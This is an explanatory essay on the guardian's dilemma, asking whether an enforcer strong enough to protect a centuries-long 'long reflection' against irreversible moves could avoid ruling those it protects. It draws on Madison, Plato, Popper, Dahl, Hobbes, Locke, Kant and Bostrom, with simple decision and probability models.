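# The guardian's dilemma: can an enforcer protect humanity's deliberation without ruling it?

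## The dilemma and why protecting deliberation raises it

The guardian's dilemma is that anything strong enough to protect people is also strong enough to dominate them. It arises whenever people design a state, an army or a police force. Political scientists study a narrower version, called the guardianship dilemma, in which an army able to defend a government can also overthrow it.

Some philosophers have recently given the general problem a new setting by proposing that humanity deliberate, perhaps for centuries, before anyone takes a step that later generations could not undo. An enforcer would then have to stop the people who will not wait. The enforcer could be any person, body or alliance with the power to stop others from making forbidden moves. If it could stop everyone on Earth, it might also be able to impose its own will on them, and doing so would end the deliberation.

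### Two classic statements

James Madison stated his version of the dilemma during the campaign to ratify the United States Constitution, in *The Federalist 51*, published in a New York newspaper on 6 February 1788 under the name Publius. The constitution divided power among several departments on paper, but he had concluded that such "exterior provisions are found to be inadequate" to keep them apart in practice. He also described a more general problem. Those who frame a government of men over men must "first enable the government to control the governed" and then "oblige it to control itself" (quoted in the modern spelling of Teaching American History's *Federalist No. 51*). The second task arises only if the first succeeds, since a government too weak to control anyone protects nobody and needs no restraint. Madison considered dependence on the people the primary control, but thought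 experience had shown that others were needed too. His own remedy was to set officials' ambitions against one another.

The political scientist Barry Weingast reached the same difficulty through economics. Markets need a state that protects property and enforces contracts, but Weingast (1995) observed in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* that a state strong enough to do this is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. People have little reason to trust a promise not to confiscate when the ruler can break it without consequence, and they build less when they expect to lose what they build. Even a ruler who sincerely wants prosperity faces this problem, because sincerity is hard to prove. Weingast looked for institutions that "credibly commit the state to honor economic and political rights", and found them in the federalism of England and the United States during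 their economic rise. In a working paper with the same title, Weingast (1992) extended the point to reforms then under way, arguing that China was doing better than the former Soviet Union partly because it had secured a suitable political basis for them.

Both men were thinking about one government in a world of many. A subject of a bad government could sometimes flee it, outlive it or hope for foreign help. Those options shrink or disappear when the enforcer has to cover everyone.

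### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a three-phase strategy for humanity, quoted in *What is existential security*: reach existential security, carry out the long reflection, then achieve humanity's potential. Existential security means "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", and existential risk is the danger of extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Humanity is far from that place by Ord's estimate, which put the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six, according to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

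The long reflection is the middle phase, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what kind of future would be best before committing itself to one. In passages reproduced in *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord says that it would ideally find the true answer, if moral questions have one. Failing that, he would settle for the answer on which people would converge under ideal conditions of reflection, or, if even convergence proved impossible, for the best conciliation between the remaining views. He guesses that this would be worth "centuries (or more)", because he suspects that present values still contain grave mistakes. In *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from the book, Ord (2020) grants that persecution has declined over the centuries but argues that even the most progressive countries have far to go, for example in the treatment of animals in the meat industry.

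William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, gave a similar account in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The extracts in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* describe a stable world, "safe from calamity", in which people debate the nature of the good life for many centuries before spreading to the stars. In an earlier interview, he imagined ten billion people working on the question for 10,000 years. He also wants many different societies existing side by side, with fairly free migration between them, so that people's choices of where to live give some evidence about which societies are better.

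That adds to the enforcer's job. In the same extracts, MacAskill worries that one culture might grow strong enough to subdue the rest, militarily or economically, and he suggests international norms or laws to limit each country's population, modeled on antitrust law. Such a law would bind whichever country was strongest at the time, and it is hard to see who could enforce it except something even stronger.

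Neither philosopher offers a detailed plan. *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord has since explained that he did not intend an exact proposal. The essay concedes that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years while people reflected, but argues that AI-assisted thinking might achieve more in a few years than unaided humans could in that millennium. If so, the enforcer would serve for a much shorter time, but would still need the same reach during it.

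### What counts as an irreversible move

An irreversible move is an act that later generations could not undo, or could undo only with prohibitive difficulty. Settling space is the standard example. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* summarises MacAskill's worry that the first settlers' norms, laws and distribution of power could determine who gets to use other worlds far into the future.

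Another example is the building of a dominant superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. In passages quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill worries that an AGI could outlast any human ruler and preserve its owners' values indefinitely, because people can copy software exactly and move it between machines. He calls this lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become practically permanent. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, an essay critical of the idea of a long reflection, would add geo-engineering and changes to the human genome to the list.

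How much an enforcer must police depends on what counts as a "prohibitive cost". A strict reading covers very little besides extinction and a few acts close to it, while a loose one covers a good part of ordinary history, since nobody could now reverse the spread of industry or of the major languages without sacrifices no one would accept. A broader definition gives the enforcer more people to watch and more acts to forbid, so two advocates of a long reflection who define the term differently may be asking for enforcers of very different sizes.

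The enforcer may also belong on the list. Stocker argues that removing the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single power with a nuclear monopoly. Whether to create either is exactly the sort of question the long reflection exists to examine, so creating one to protect the reflection could pre-empt part of it. Reason's explanation of MacAskill's view includes world government among its examples of lock-in.

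### Why one defector is enough

Many joint projects survive some cheating. If one country ignores an emissions agreement, everyone else's cuts still do some good. But a single cheater can usually defeat an agreement to put off irreversible moves. If one group launches a fleet that claims the galaxy, or switches on a system that nobody can later switch off, the rest of humanity may go on debating but can no longer decide the outcome.

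This risk grows over time. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 states, companies and other groups could make such a move, and that each had a one in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them did so would be about 37% over 500 years and around two in a billion over MacAskill's 10,000 years.

Nor would the risks really be independent, because each actor watches the others. Stocker's argument is that whoever moves first may gain so much that breaking the reflection is selfishly rational, and that the expectation of a break makes breaking more attractive still. A small model shows when this works. Let $R$ be what an actor expects from a completed reflection, $W$ what it gets by moving first, and $L$ what it gets if somebody else moves first, with $R > W > L$. If $q$ is the probability that everyone else holds back, waiting is the better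 choice only when

$$qR + (1-q)L \geq W, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q \geq \frac{W-L}{R-L}.$$

With $R = 100$, $W = 60$ and $L = 0$, an actor will wait if it is at least 60% sure that all the others will wait. If coming second is much worse, with $L = -200$, the actor needs to be about 87% sure, even though it values the prize no more than before. Stocker gives a historical parallel: it may have been rational for the Allies to develop nuclear weapons, despite the danger to humanity, in order to deny them to the Axis powers. An actor that is neither greedy nor wicked may therefore defect because it fears that a worse actor will.

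Stocker goes further and says that if everyone knew breaking was rational, everyone would know the chance of completion was zero. That seems too strong as a general claim, because in the model a group of actors who all start with enough trust in one another can go on waiting. His conclusion does follow if even one capable actor prefers the prize to its share in the finished reflection ($W > R$), and he gives a decent reason to expect one. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and nearly all of those people would die before the end, so $R$ may be close to zero for a selfish person.

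Stocker thinks authoritarian institutions would become necessary at this point. An enforcer lowers $W$, because a first move that the enforcer will intercept is worth little. This in turn raises $q$, because each actor can expect the others to realize this too.

There may also be less time to arrange this than Ord's sequence of phases suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade and bring hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, including those about races to grab resources beyond Earth. If they are right, institutions built for a slower world would have to stop defectors before humanity reaches existential security.

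### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. Humanity can deliberate safely only if someone stops every actor who would otherwise make an irreversible move.
2. Stopping every such actor, however unwilling, takes force superior to theirs.
3. Whoever holds superior force can turn it to other ends, including rule over the people under its protection.
4. Nothing stronger remains to prevent that.
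5. Therefore the protected depend on the enforcer's will.

The conclusion is that the deliberation would depend on the enforcer, which does not mean that the enforcer will do anything bad. It becomes an objection only if this dependence is worse than leaving the deliberation unprotected. The reason to think it might be worse is the danger of capture, in which the enforcer comes to serve the private ends of those who run it or of a faction. An enforcer that can block every irreversible move can also make one itself, and nobody else could block it. Even a benevolent enforcer that permanently fixed good values in place would fall short of what MacAskill wants. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he prefers open-minded values if lock-in is coming anyway, but thinks it would be better still to remove the risk of lock-in altogether.

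Seven answers to the argument have had serious defenders. Plato accepted the dependence and tried to make the guardians' will good by selecting and educating them. Thomas Hobbes also accepted it, as necessary for peace, arguing that any power able to check the sovereign would itself be the sovereign. The economist Mancur Olson argued that dependence need not do much harm, because a ruler who expects to tax the same people for years benefits from their prosperity.

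Madison rejects premise 4 because he thinks rival departments inside the government can hold one another back. Advocates of mutual vetoes, which let each of several parties block the others, reject premise 2 because blocking a move may take much less than supremacy. Weingast, in his later work on citizens who resist a ruler together, also rejects premise 4, but he places the stronger power in the population. Those who want no guardian at all, including critics of the long reflection, reject premise 1. None of the seven answers depends on denying premise 3. An enforcer that could do one narrow task and nothing else would make that premise false, but whether anyone could build one is a separate question.

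### Capacity, motive and cooperation

Three things must go wrong before an enforcer actually rules, and they are easy to overlook in moving from "can be turned to other ends" to "depend on the enforcer's will". The enforcer must have the capacity to overcome resistance by force. The people in command must also have a motive, which means they must want to rule. Finally, they need cooperation, since no commander governs alone. Soldiers, officials and technicians must carry out the orders, and most of the population must put up with them.

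The ability to seize power and the wish to seize it don't always occur together. Many armies could seize the capital, but their officers don't want to, and a general who does may find that the troops won't leave their barracks.

Madison's best-known line is about motive: "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." He added that angels in office would need no controls. Because men are not angels, he turned to arrangements that would work on ambitious men. Weingast's statement is about what a government is able to do, whatever its motives, so the problem he describes remains even under a well-meaning ruler.

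A remedy for one of the three can leave the others unchanged. Selecting guardians carefully improves their motives but does not limit their capacity, so the selection has to succeed again with every successor. Cutting capacity protects people from the enforcer, but under premise 2 it needs that same capacity against defectors, and a weapon that can stop a forbidden launch can usually be used for other purposes.

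Cooperation is different in this respect, at least while enforcement needs people, because soldiers and officials can tell one order from another. They might help to stop a reckless launch but refuse to arrest a parliament, so an enforcer staffed by such people could be strong for the first purpose and weak for the second. Whether they would refuse depends on what each expects the rest to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI-enabled autocracy among the dangers of the coming decades, and a ruler whose machines did the work of soldiers and clerks would need much less cooperation.

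## Choosing good guardians: Plato and Popper

The oldest of the seven answers is to shape the enforcer's motives. In Plato's *The Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates and his companions design an ideal city with a class of professional soldiers, the guardians. The guardians need their strength against invaders, and the farmers and craftsmen they protect do not train for war. Plato therefore leaves them strong and tries to produce guardians who would never want to misuse their strength.

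### Making guardians safe

Plato's guardians have to be "dangerous to their enemies, and gentle to their friends", but the spirit that makes a good fighter tends to make him savage with everyone. Socrates briefly thinks that no one could be both, until he recalls that a well-bred dog is gentle with people it knows and fierce with strangers. Plato adds, half joking, that such a dog is a philosopher because it tells friend from enemy only by whether it knows them, and he concludes that a human guardian must love learning.

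Plato described the guardian's dilemma more than two thousand years before Madison. In Book III he calls it monstrous for a shepherd to keep dogs that turn on the sheep out of hunger, indiscipline or bad habit. He warns that the city's soldiers, who are stronger than its citizens, may likewise become "savage tyrants instead of friends and allies".

Education is the main safeguard. It starts in early childhood with stories, music and gymnastics. Examiners watch the pupils throughout and expose them to fear, pain, pleasure and deception, to see who holds on to the conviction that one must do what is best for the city. Book VII adds a timetable for the best pupils: ten years of mathematics from the age of twenty, five of philosophical argument, then fifteen in military and other offices. Those who have passed every stage take their turn at ruling only when they reach fifty.

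The guardians also live under rules meant to leave them little to gain. At the end of Book III, Plato forbids them gold, silver and any private property beyond necessities. They eat together, live in houses that anyone may enter, and receive from the citizens enough for the year with nothing left over. He argues that guardians who owned land and money would acquire interests opposed to those of the citizens. Book V abolishes the guardians' private families, so no parent knows which child is theirs and nobody has an heir to enrich.

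Finally, Plato holds that the best-governed city is the one whose rulers are least eager to rule. His philosophers would rather study, but they accept office as a duty. In Book I, he says good people agree to rule because worse people will rule them if they refuse.

Plato's living conditions help with a weakness in selecting rulers by testing them, which is that a candidate who wants power has a reason to behave well until he gets it. Suppose that ten candidates in a hundred would abuse supreme power, and that a test passes 90% of the honest ones but only 20% of the dangerous ones. Of the 83 who pass, two are dangerous, or about 2.4%. If the dangerous candidates learn what the examiners want and pass as often as the honest ones, the share goes back to 10%, the same as with no test. The living conditions give them less reason to learn, because a man who wants a palace and a dynasty is unlikely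 to spend thirty years pretending if the reward is to live in a barracks and have children he cannot identify.

But wealth is only one of the things people want from office. Robert Dahl's *On Democracy* (1998) quotes Benjamin Franklin, who told the Constitutional Convention of 1787 that two passions powerfully influence human affairs, ambition and avarice. Plato's rules remove the rewards of avarice but leave those of ambition as large as possible. The rulers also administer the rules themselves, so a ruler who comes to want a palace can lift the ban on owning one, and the citizens cannot stop him.

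### Who guards the guardians?

Plato's speakers come close to addressing this gap once, in Book III, but don't pursue it. During a discussion of drunkenness, Socrates' companion Glaucon says it would be ridiculous for a guardian to need a guardian.

People now usually put the objection in the words of the Roman poet Juvenal: *quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, "who will guard the guardians?" The line comes from his sixth satire and is about a wife, not government. In the translation in Cherwell's *Beyond Juvenal* (2018), Juvenal is answering friends who advise a husband to lock up his wife. He replies that she plans ahead and begins with the guards. The political use came later. For example, according to Wikipedia's *Satire VI*, the line served as an epigraph to the Tower Commission's report on the Iran-Contra affair under Ronald Reagan.

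In the original joke, the wife targets the guards because they guard her, a detail the slogan leaves out. Even a guardian with sound motives becomes the person others have most reason to bribe, flatter or deceive.

Aristotle, who studied under Plato for about twenty years, raised different objections in Book II of his *Politics*. He thought the scheme would create two hostile cities in one, with the guardians as a garrison among the other citizens. He also thought that keeping the same people permanently in office would cause resentment, especially among spirited and warlike men, and he preferred that citizens take turns where they are naturally equal. He doubted that the ban on property would do what Plato hoped, because people who own things in common quarrel more than those who don't, and he blamed the evils of private property on human wickedness. If he was right, the ban leaves the cause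 of those evils in place and provokes the soldiers on whom the city depends.

Plato later moved some way towards law. In the *Laws*, his last dialogue, the main speaker says that even someone who understood perfectly what was good for the city would not stay true to it if he ruled without answering to anybody. He still maintains that a person with true knowledge would need no laws, but says such people hardly exist, so he settles for law as second best. The citizens of the new city elect 37 guardians of the laws, who may serve only between the ages of fifty and seventy. Auditors examine the conduct of officials, and any citizen may prosecute an auditor who turns bad after his election. Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl* (2019), a blog review of Dahl's work, says Plato partly abandoned guardianship here, keeping the position but changing its role.

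The word "partial" seems right. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1945) points out that Plato's *Laws* also provides for a Nocturnal Council to deal with people who hold the wrong opinions about the gods. Those who refuse to recant face death for impiety, the charge on which Athens had executed Socrates.

### Popper's replacement question

Popper's main objection would stand even if Plato's training worked fairly well. He argues that once people treat "Who should rule?" as the basic question of politics, they can hardly avoid answering "the best" or "the wisest", since nobody would propose the worst. He considers this answer useless because even those who give it admit that rulers are not always good or wise. He would instead ask how people can organize their institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. In a later essay, now published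 as The Economist's *From the archives*, he described Marx as still asking who should rule, the workers or the capitalists.

Popper argues that the old question rests on an assumption he calls the theory of unchecked sovereignty. The theory holds that somebody always has practically unlimited power, and the only issue is who. He thinks this is factually false, because even the most powerful tyrant depends on "his secret police, his henchmen and his hangmen", and has to pacify them or play one group against another.

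Popper also thinks it is paradoxical. Suppose a constitution gives the final word on everything to the wisest person. The wisest person may conclude that the best person should rule instead, and the best person may conclude that the majority should. The majority may then choose a tyrant, which Popper says has happened a number of times. Someone who believes in unlimited majority rule must then oppose the tyrant, because only the majority may rule, and also obey him, because the majority chose him. Giving the final word to the law doesn't solve the problem, because the law can require obedience to one man, as the early Greek philosopher Heraclitus noticed.

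A defender of rule by the wisest could reply that the ruler may do anything except give the power away. That removes the contradiction, but the ruler is now bound by a rule that someone else has to uphold. An enforcer with the final word on how to protect humanity's deliberation raises the same problem, because it might sincerely decide that the deliberation has gone on long enough. Preventing this requires a limit on the enforcer, however wise it is.

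Popper avoids the paradox by starting from the need to resist tyranny instead of the question of who has a right to rule. He calls a government democratic if the ruled can remove it without bloodshed, for example through a general election, and a tyranny if they can remove it only by a successful revolution, which in most cases they cannot achieve. He does not claim that democracies choose better policies than a benevolent tyrant would.

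He also attacks the idea of selection, arguing that intellectual excellence requires a critical and independent mind, while authorities tend to promote people who believe them and respond to their influence. A school in which rulers train their successors will therefore pass over those most likely to notice the rulers' mistakes. This looks like a serious problem for rulers who have to govern well for centuries, but it is a smaller one for an enforcer that only has to stop a few specified acts, because that job requires reliability more than originality.

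Popper's historical evidence is weaker. He counts at least nine tyrants among Plato's one-time pupils and associates. One of them, Callippus, a member of Plato's Academy, helped Plato's friend Dio take Syracuse, then murdered Dio and ruled as tyrant for thirteen months. But Popper does not say how many pupils Plato had, and these men had not gone through the program of the *Republic*, with its barracks and its ban on property and family. Their careers suggest that studying with Plato was not enough to make someone a good ruler. Nobody knows whether the full program would be enough, since no city has tried it.

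Some scholars dispute Popper's reading of Plato. Belangia, in *Plato contra Popper on 'Who should rule?'*, calls it a basic misunderstanding to see Plato as a theorist of absolute government. Others read the *Republic* as ironic, meant to show that philosophers cannot be kings. Even if they are right about Plato, Popper's objection still applies to everyone who has since proposed entrusting power to the wise.

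### Could anyone verify a guardian?

Dahl regarded guardianship as the most important rival to democracy. *Democracy and its critics* (Dahl, 1989) has one chapter on the idea and another on the case against it. Dahl had already examined guardianship in *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture he gave in Chile, based on his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. There he grants that probably no other set of policies supports the case for guardians better than nuclear strategy, since few subjects are as complex and none has greater potential consequences.

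Even there, he argues, the hardest decisions are moral. Someone has to decide whether a state may threaten a war that it would be wrong to fight, which targets it may choose, and when it should surrender. The training of a physicist or a general gives him no special competence in such matters and may blunt his moral sense.

Dahl is nearly as doubtful about technical competence. American planners put several independently targeted warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union did the same, and arms control became harder, as many critics had predicted from common sense. As late as 1982, the warning center of the North American air defense command lacked a reliable emergency power supply. Dahl also cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 for certain, while another had a one-third chance of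 saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first. When the experimenters described the same options in different words, most chose the gamble, and sophisticated respondents reversed themselves as often as naive ones.

Even a knowledgeable guardian would also need the will to pursue the common good. Dahl distinguishes delegating authority from giving it up. A patient who follows a doctor's advice can still refuse the treatment, but people who accept guardians can take back their authority only by revolution. They would therefore need to be very sure of their choice, and Dahl finds that nobody has developed a satisfactory way to identify, recruit and train guardians, or to remove those who fail. In a later book, he adds the problem of succession. If guardians choose their own successors, an aristocracy of talent may decay into an oligarchy of birth, and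 if they don't, it is unclear who should.

Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects Dahl's arguments and concludes that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have to a higher degree than others. That may well be true, but it does not follow that others can identify these people, or that they would stay the same in office. Popper and Dahl both cite Lord Acton's remark about the corrupting effect of power, but a long list of bad rulers could mean either that power makes people worse or that bad people are good at getting it. Better tests would help if the problem is that bad people gain office, but much less if power makes people worse, because examiners cannot observe how someone behaves with supreme power before he has it.

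The selection must also succeed every time. If a new ruler takes over every 25 years, and each independently has a 99% chance of remaining trustworthy, the chance that all twenty rulers over 500 years do so is about 82%. If each has a 95% chance, it is about 36%. Over MacAskill's 10,000 years, it is less than 2% even if each ruler has a 99% chance.

Dahl's doubts about moral competence apply to the guardian of a long reflection because, if present values contain grave mistakes, as Ord suspects, nobody yet has a reliable standard for certifying a guardian's moral knowledge. An enforcer would need less of that knowledge than Plato's philosophers, since it would only have to recognize irreversible moves and otherwise stay out of the debate. But recognizing those moves takes judgment about when undoing them would be too difficult or harmful, and staying out takes self-restraint that no one knows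 how to verify.

### Removing an enforcer

Popper's answer fits irreversible moves less well than it fits ordinary politics. Elections are good at limiting damage that builds up over years, such as bad laws and wasteful spending, but they do little about damage done in a single act. Popper would accept a bad policy in a democracy rather than submit to a wise tyranny, as long as people can still work for a peaceful change. If a majority dismisses the enforcer in order to launch a fleet to claim the galaxy, later majorities cannot reverse that decision. The same is true if the enforcer makes such a move during its own term, because voting it out afterwards comes too late.

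An enforcer might also lose the vote and stay, since an election does not physically remove anyone. A defeated government leaves because its officials, police and soldiers would stop obeying it if it stayed, or because it expects that they would. Popper partly allows for this. His definition of democracy includes traditions that make it hard for those in power to destroy its institutions, and he says every ruler is checked as long as no one man can gather enough physical power to dominate everyone else. He also compares institutions to fortresses, which need good design and good people to man them. So character matters in his scheme too, specifically that of the many people who would have to disobey, though removal can succeed even if some of them still obey.

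Still, a removable enforcer presupposes a stronger power, such as Weingast's united citizens, and Hobbes would have called that power the real sovereign.

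## One undivided sovereign: Hobbes and Locke

Plato hoped to make the guardians good. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that people need a supreme power whether or not its holder is good, and that attempts to limit it either fail or create a different supreme power. In the previous ten years, England had fought a civil war, executed its king and become a republic whose authority ultimately depended on Oliver Cromwell's army.

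### From insecurity to a sovereign

Hobbes starts with people who have no government. They are roughly equal in that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others. They quarrel over gain, over reputation and, most importantly for his argument, out of distrust. A man who fears his neighbors can best protect himself by overpowering them before they attack. Since some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, even those who would be content with little have to overpower others to protect themselves. Stocker's argument that a long reflection would tempt actors to move first has much the same structure.

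War in this sense does not require constant fighting. Hobbes compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Nobody farms or builds in such conditions, because nobody can count on keeping the results. He does not believe the whole world ever lived like this. As evidence for his account, he points out that people lock their doors and chests even where there are laws and armed officers, and that people used to peaceful government sink into this way of life when civil war breaks out.

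Everyone would be safer if everyone gave up the right to do whatever he thinks his safety requires. But whoever gives it up first has no protection from the rest, and Hobbes warns that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". A small alliance isn't enough, because a few more men on the other side can defeat it. A commander appointed for a single war isn't enough either, since the allies fall out once they have won. The enforcer of a long reflection would also be temporary by design, so if Hobbes is right, people would return to war when it stood down, unless their deliberation had removed the reasons for fighting.

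Hobbes's solution is for people to confer all their power on one man or one assembly. Each person agrees with every other to give up his right of governing himself to this ruler, on condition that the other does the same. Hobbes prefers a monarch, but his argument works equally well for a parliament, as long as it can reach a single decision.

Hobbes's sovereign makes no promise to his subjects. He could not have made an agreement with them as a body, because they were not a body until they had a sovereign. Separate promises to each of them would be void, because each has authorized everything the sovereign does and would therefore be the author of any breach. This second reason is hard to accept, since people who ask for protection do not usually mean to authorize their protector to rob them. But Hobbes has a more practical reason that doesn't depend on it. If a subject claims that the sovereign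 has broken an agreement and the sovereign denies it, there is no judge to decide between them, and they are back to fighting.

### Why the sovereign must be undivided

Hobbes thinks the sovereign's powers are useless if they are separated. Courts need force to carry out their judgments, and an army needs someone who can raise money for it. He thinks England would never have split into two armies if most people had not first come to believe that the King, the Lords and the Commons shared these powers. If an assembly controls taxation, one man holds command, and laws need the consent of both and of a third party, he sees three factions instead of a government. He compares this arrangement to a man he once saw who had another man growing out of his side.

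Hobbes thinks limiting the sovereign is no better, for a reason now known as the regress argument. He spreads the argument across several chapters, and its parts fit together as follows.

1. A limit on a ruler is effective only if someone can enforce it.
2. Whoever can enforce it is more powerful than the ruler.
3. If nobody can limit this more powerful party, it is the true sovereign.
4. If somebody can, the same reasoning applies to that somebody, who needs "a third to punish the second", and so on.
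5. The series has to stop, so there is an unlimited power somewhere.

Hobbes's example is Sparta, where the kings led the armies but the real sovereigns were the ephors, the magistrates who could limit the kings. In the guardian's dilemma, the regress supports the premise that nothing stronger remains to restrain the enforcer.

Hobbes worries about even a single limit that a people imposes on itself. The Athenians once made it a capital crime to propose renewing their war for the island of Salamis, so the statesman Solon had to pretend to be mad and make the proposal in verse. Hobbes says that Athens would otherwise have had an enemy permanently at its gates. People who bound themselves to a long reflection could face the same difficulty if their own rules forbade them to deal with an emergency.

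### Locke's lions

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke agreed that people need a common judge to settle their quarrels. He objected that an absolute ruler provides one only for quarrels among his subjects. If the ruler himself injures someone, the victim has nobody on earth to appeal to, so the two are still in a state of nature with each other. The victim is worse off than he would be without a ruler, because he has lost the right to defend himself and his opponent now has an army. Locke compared people who accept such a ruler to people who guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions.

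Locke granted that the subjects of an absolute monarch have laws and courts, but he replied that any owner keeps his working animals from hurting one another, out of love for himself and the profit they bring. He also doubted that power improves people, and thought that a man who would have been insolent in the woods of America would probably be no better on a throne.

Later in the treatise, Locke argues that it is much worse to be exposed to the arbitrary will of one man who commands 100,000 others than to the arbitrary wills of 100,000 separate men. Hobbes unintentionally gives a good reason for this when he says that a crowd without a leader cannot defend itself, because its members hinder one another until they have no effective strength. The same is true of a crowd of attackers, and their victim may also find allies among them.

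Hobbes would answer that separate men join into gangs and armies, so the alternative to a sovereign is civil war. He says the worst that any government does to the people in general is "scarce sensible" (barely noticeable) compared with the miseries of such a war. This is his best answer to Locke, and many people who have lived through a civil war would agree with it.

However, it does not settle whether to limit the sovereign. Let $C$ be the harm of a civil war and $T$ the harm of a tyranny. Suppose that limits raise the chance of civil war by $\Delta c$ and lower the chance of tyranny by $\Delta t$. An unlimited sovereign is then the safer choice only if

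$$\Delta c \cdot C > \Delta t \cdot T.$$

If civil war is five times as bad as tyranny, and limits on the sovereign lower the chance of tyranny by 30 percentage points, the limits are still worth having unless they raise the chance of civil war by more than six points. So Hobbes also has to show that limits greatly increase the risk of war, and his evidence is thin. He relies mainly on the fall of the Roman republic and on the English war, whose causes people disputed even then, along with some quarrels between medieval kings and their barons or bishops. When critics ask where subjects have ever accepted such a sovereign, he replies that practice is no guide, since people everywhere might be building their houses on sand. Yet he appeals to practice himself when he says that the subjects of long-lived states never disputed the sovereign's power.

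Locke himself proposed that rulers hold power in trust for the people's good, and that the people may take it back if rulers betray that trust. The people judge whether this has happened. If the ruler rejects their judgment, Locke admits that no judge on earth remains and that they can only "appeal to heaven", by which he means fight. So he concedes that the limit on a ruler may finally rest on force, as Hobbes had said. He thinks the danger is tolerable because people put up with much misrule before they rebel, and rulers who know that the people may rebel have a reason to behave.

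Hobbes considered the claim that a king is weaker than all his subjects together. He says that if "all together" just means each of them, they have no joint strength, and if it means the people as one body, that body acts only through the sovereign. He assumes that subjects cannot organize without the ruler. Locke assumes that they can, at least when the abuse is bad enough. Whether subjects in a given country can coordinate is a practical question that neither man could settle by defining "the people".

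### What the subjects keep

The regress has another weakness within *Leviathan* itself. Hobbes says that nobody can give up the right to resist someone who comes to kill, wound or imprison him, because nobody could gain anything by such a promise. Subjects therefore keep this right after the sovereign is created. Even a justly condemned man may fight his executioners, and a soldier may in many cases refuse to fight, for example if he sends a capable substitute. Rebels who already expect a death sentence may band together to defend their lives, at least until the sovereign offers a pardon. Hobbes also holds that the duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect his subjects.

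The philosopher Jean Hampton concluded in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986) that subjects who keep this right never fully hand over their power. Each of them must keep judging whether obedience endangers him, and the sovereign rules only while enough of them judge it worthwhile to obey. If she is right, the regress does not end with an unlimited ruler even on Hobbes's own assumptions, because the ruler depends on his subjects' continuing decisions to obey.

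Hobbes has some protection against this, because he denies that anyone may resist the sovereign in defense of another person, guilty or innocent. A prisoner who fights his guards alone will lose, so his right to defend himself does the sovereign little harm as long as everyone else stands by. Hampton's diagnosis matters most when the ruler threatens many people at once, or when the soldiers conclude that obeying is more dangerous than refusing. Rulers know this and take care to threaten people a few at a time and to keep the soldiers content. Hampton shows that a sovereign depends on his subjects, as Popper said tyrants depend on their henchmen, but a ruler can depend on people who have very little control over what he does.

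### The argument at world scale

Hobbes did not ask for a sovereign over the whole world. He saw that kings face one another like gladiators, with their weapons pointed and spies in each other's countries. But because they protect their subjects' work, this hostility does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government. That is a reason for having a separate sovereign for each state only as long as most people can survive wars between states and small groups cannot do what armies do.

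In *Perpetual Peace*, written in the 1790s, Immanuel Kant opposed putting the world under one monarch. He expected laws to lose force as a state grew, so that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism, crushing what was good in people before collapsing into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states, with peace resting on a balance between vigorously competing powers rather than, as under despotism, on "the graveyard of freedom". The collapse he expected would at least end the despotism. But his prediction depends on distant places being hard to rule, and a government that could easily watch everyone might not have that difficulty.

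Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the dangers of a world without anything like such a government, which might make people want one. Bostrom had earlier used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship.

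He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic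 residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

- **Type-1 ("easy nukes")**: a weapon is so destructive and easy to use that some individual or small group will use it. He imagines a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.
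- **Type-2a ("safe first strike")**: powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction, as nuclear states would if whoever struck first could destroy the other's arsenal.
- **Type-2b ("worse global warming")**: a great many actors each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- **Type-0 ("surprising strangelets")**: a technology has a hidden danger, so that even people who coordinate well go ahead with it and destroy themselves by accident.

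A Type-1 weapon would undermine Locke's comparison. He could treat 100,000 separate men as a lesser danger than one ruler who commands them because no one of them could do much harm alone. If any of them could destroy a city, each would be as dangerous as the ruler, and there would be far more of them.

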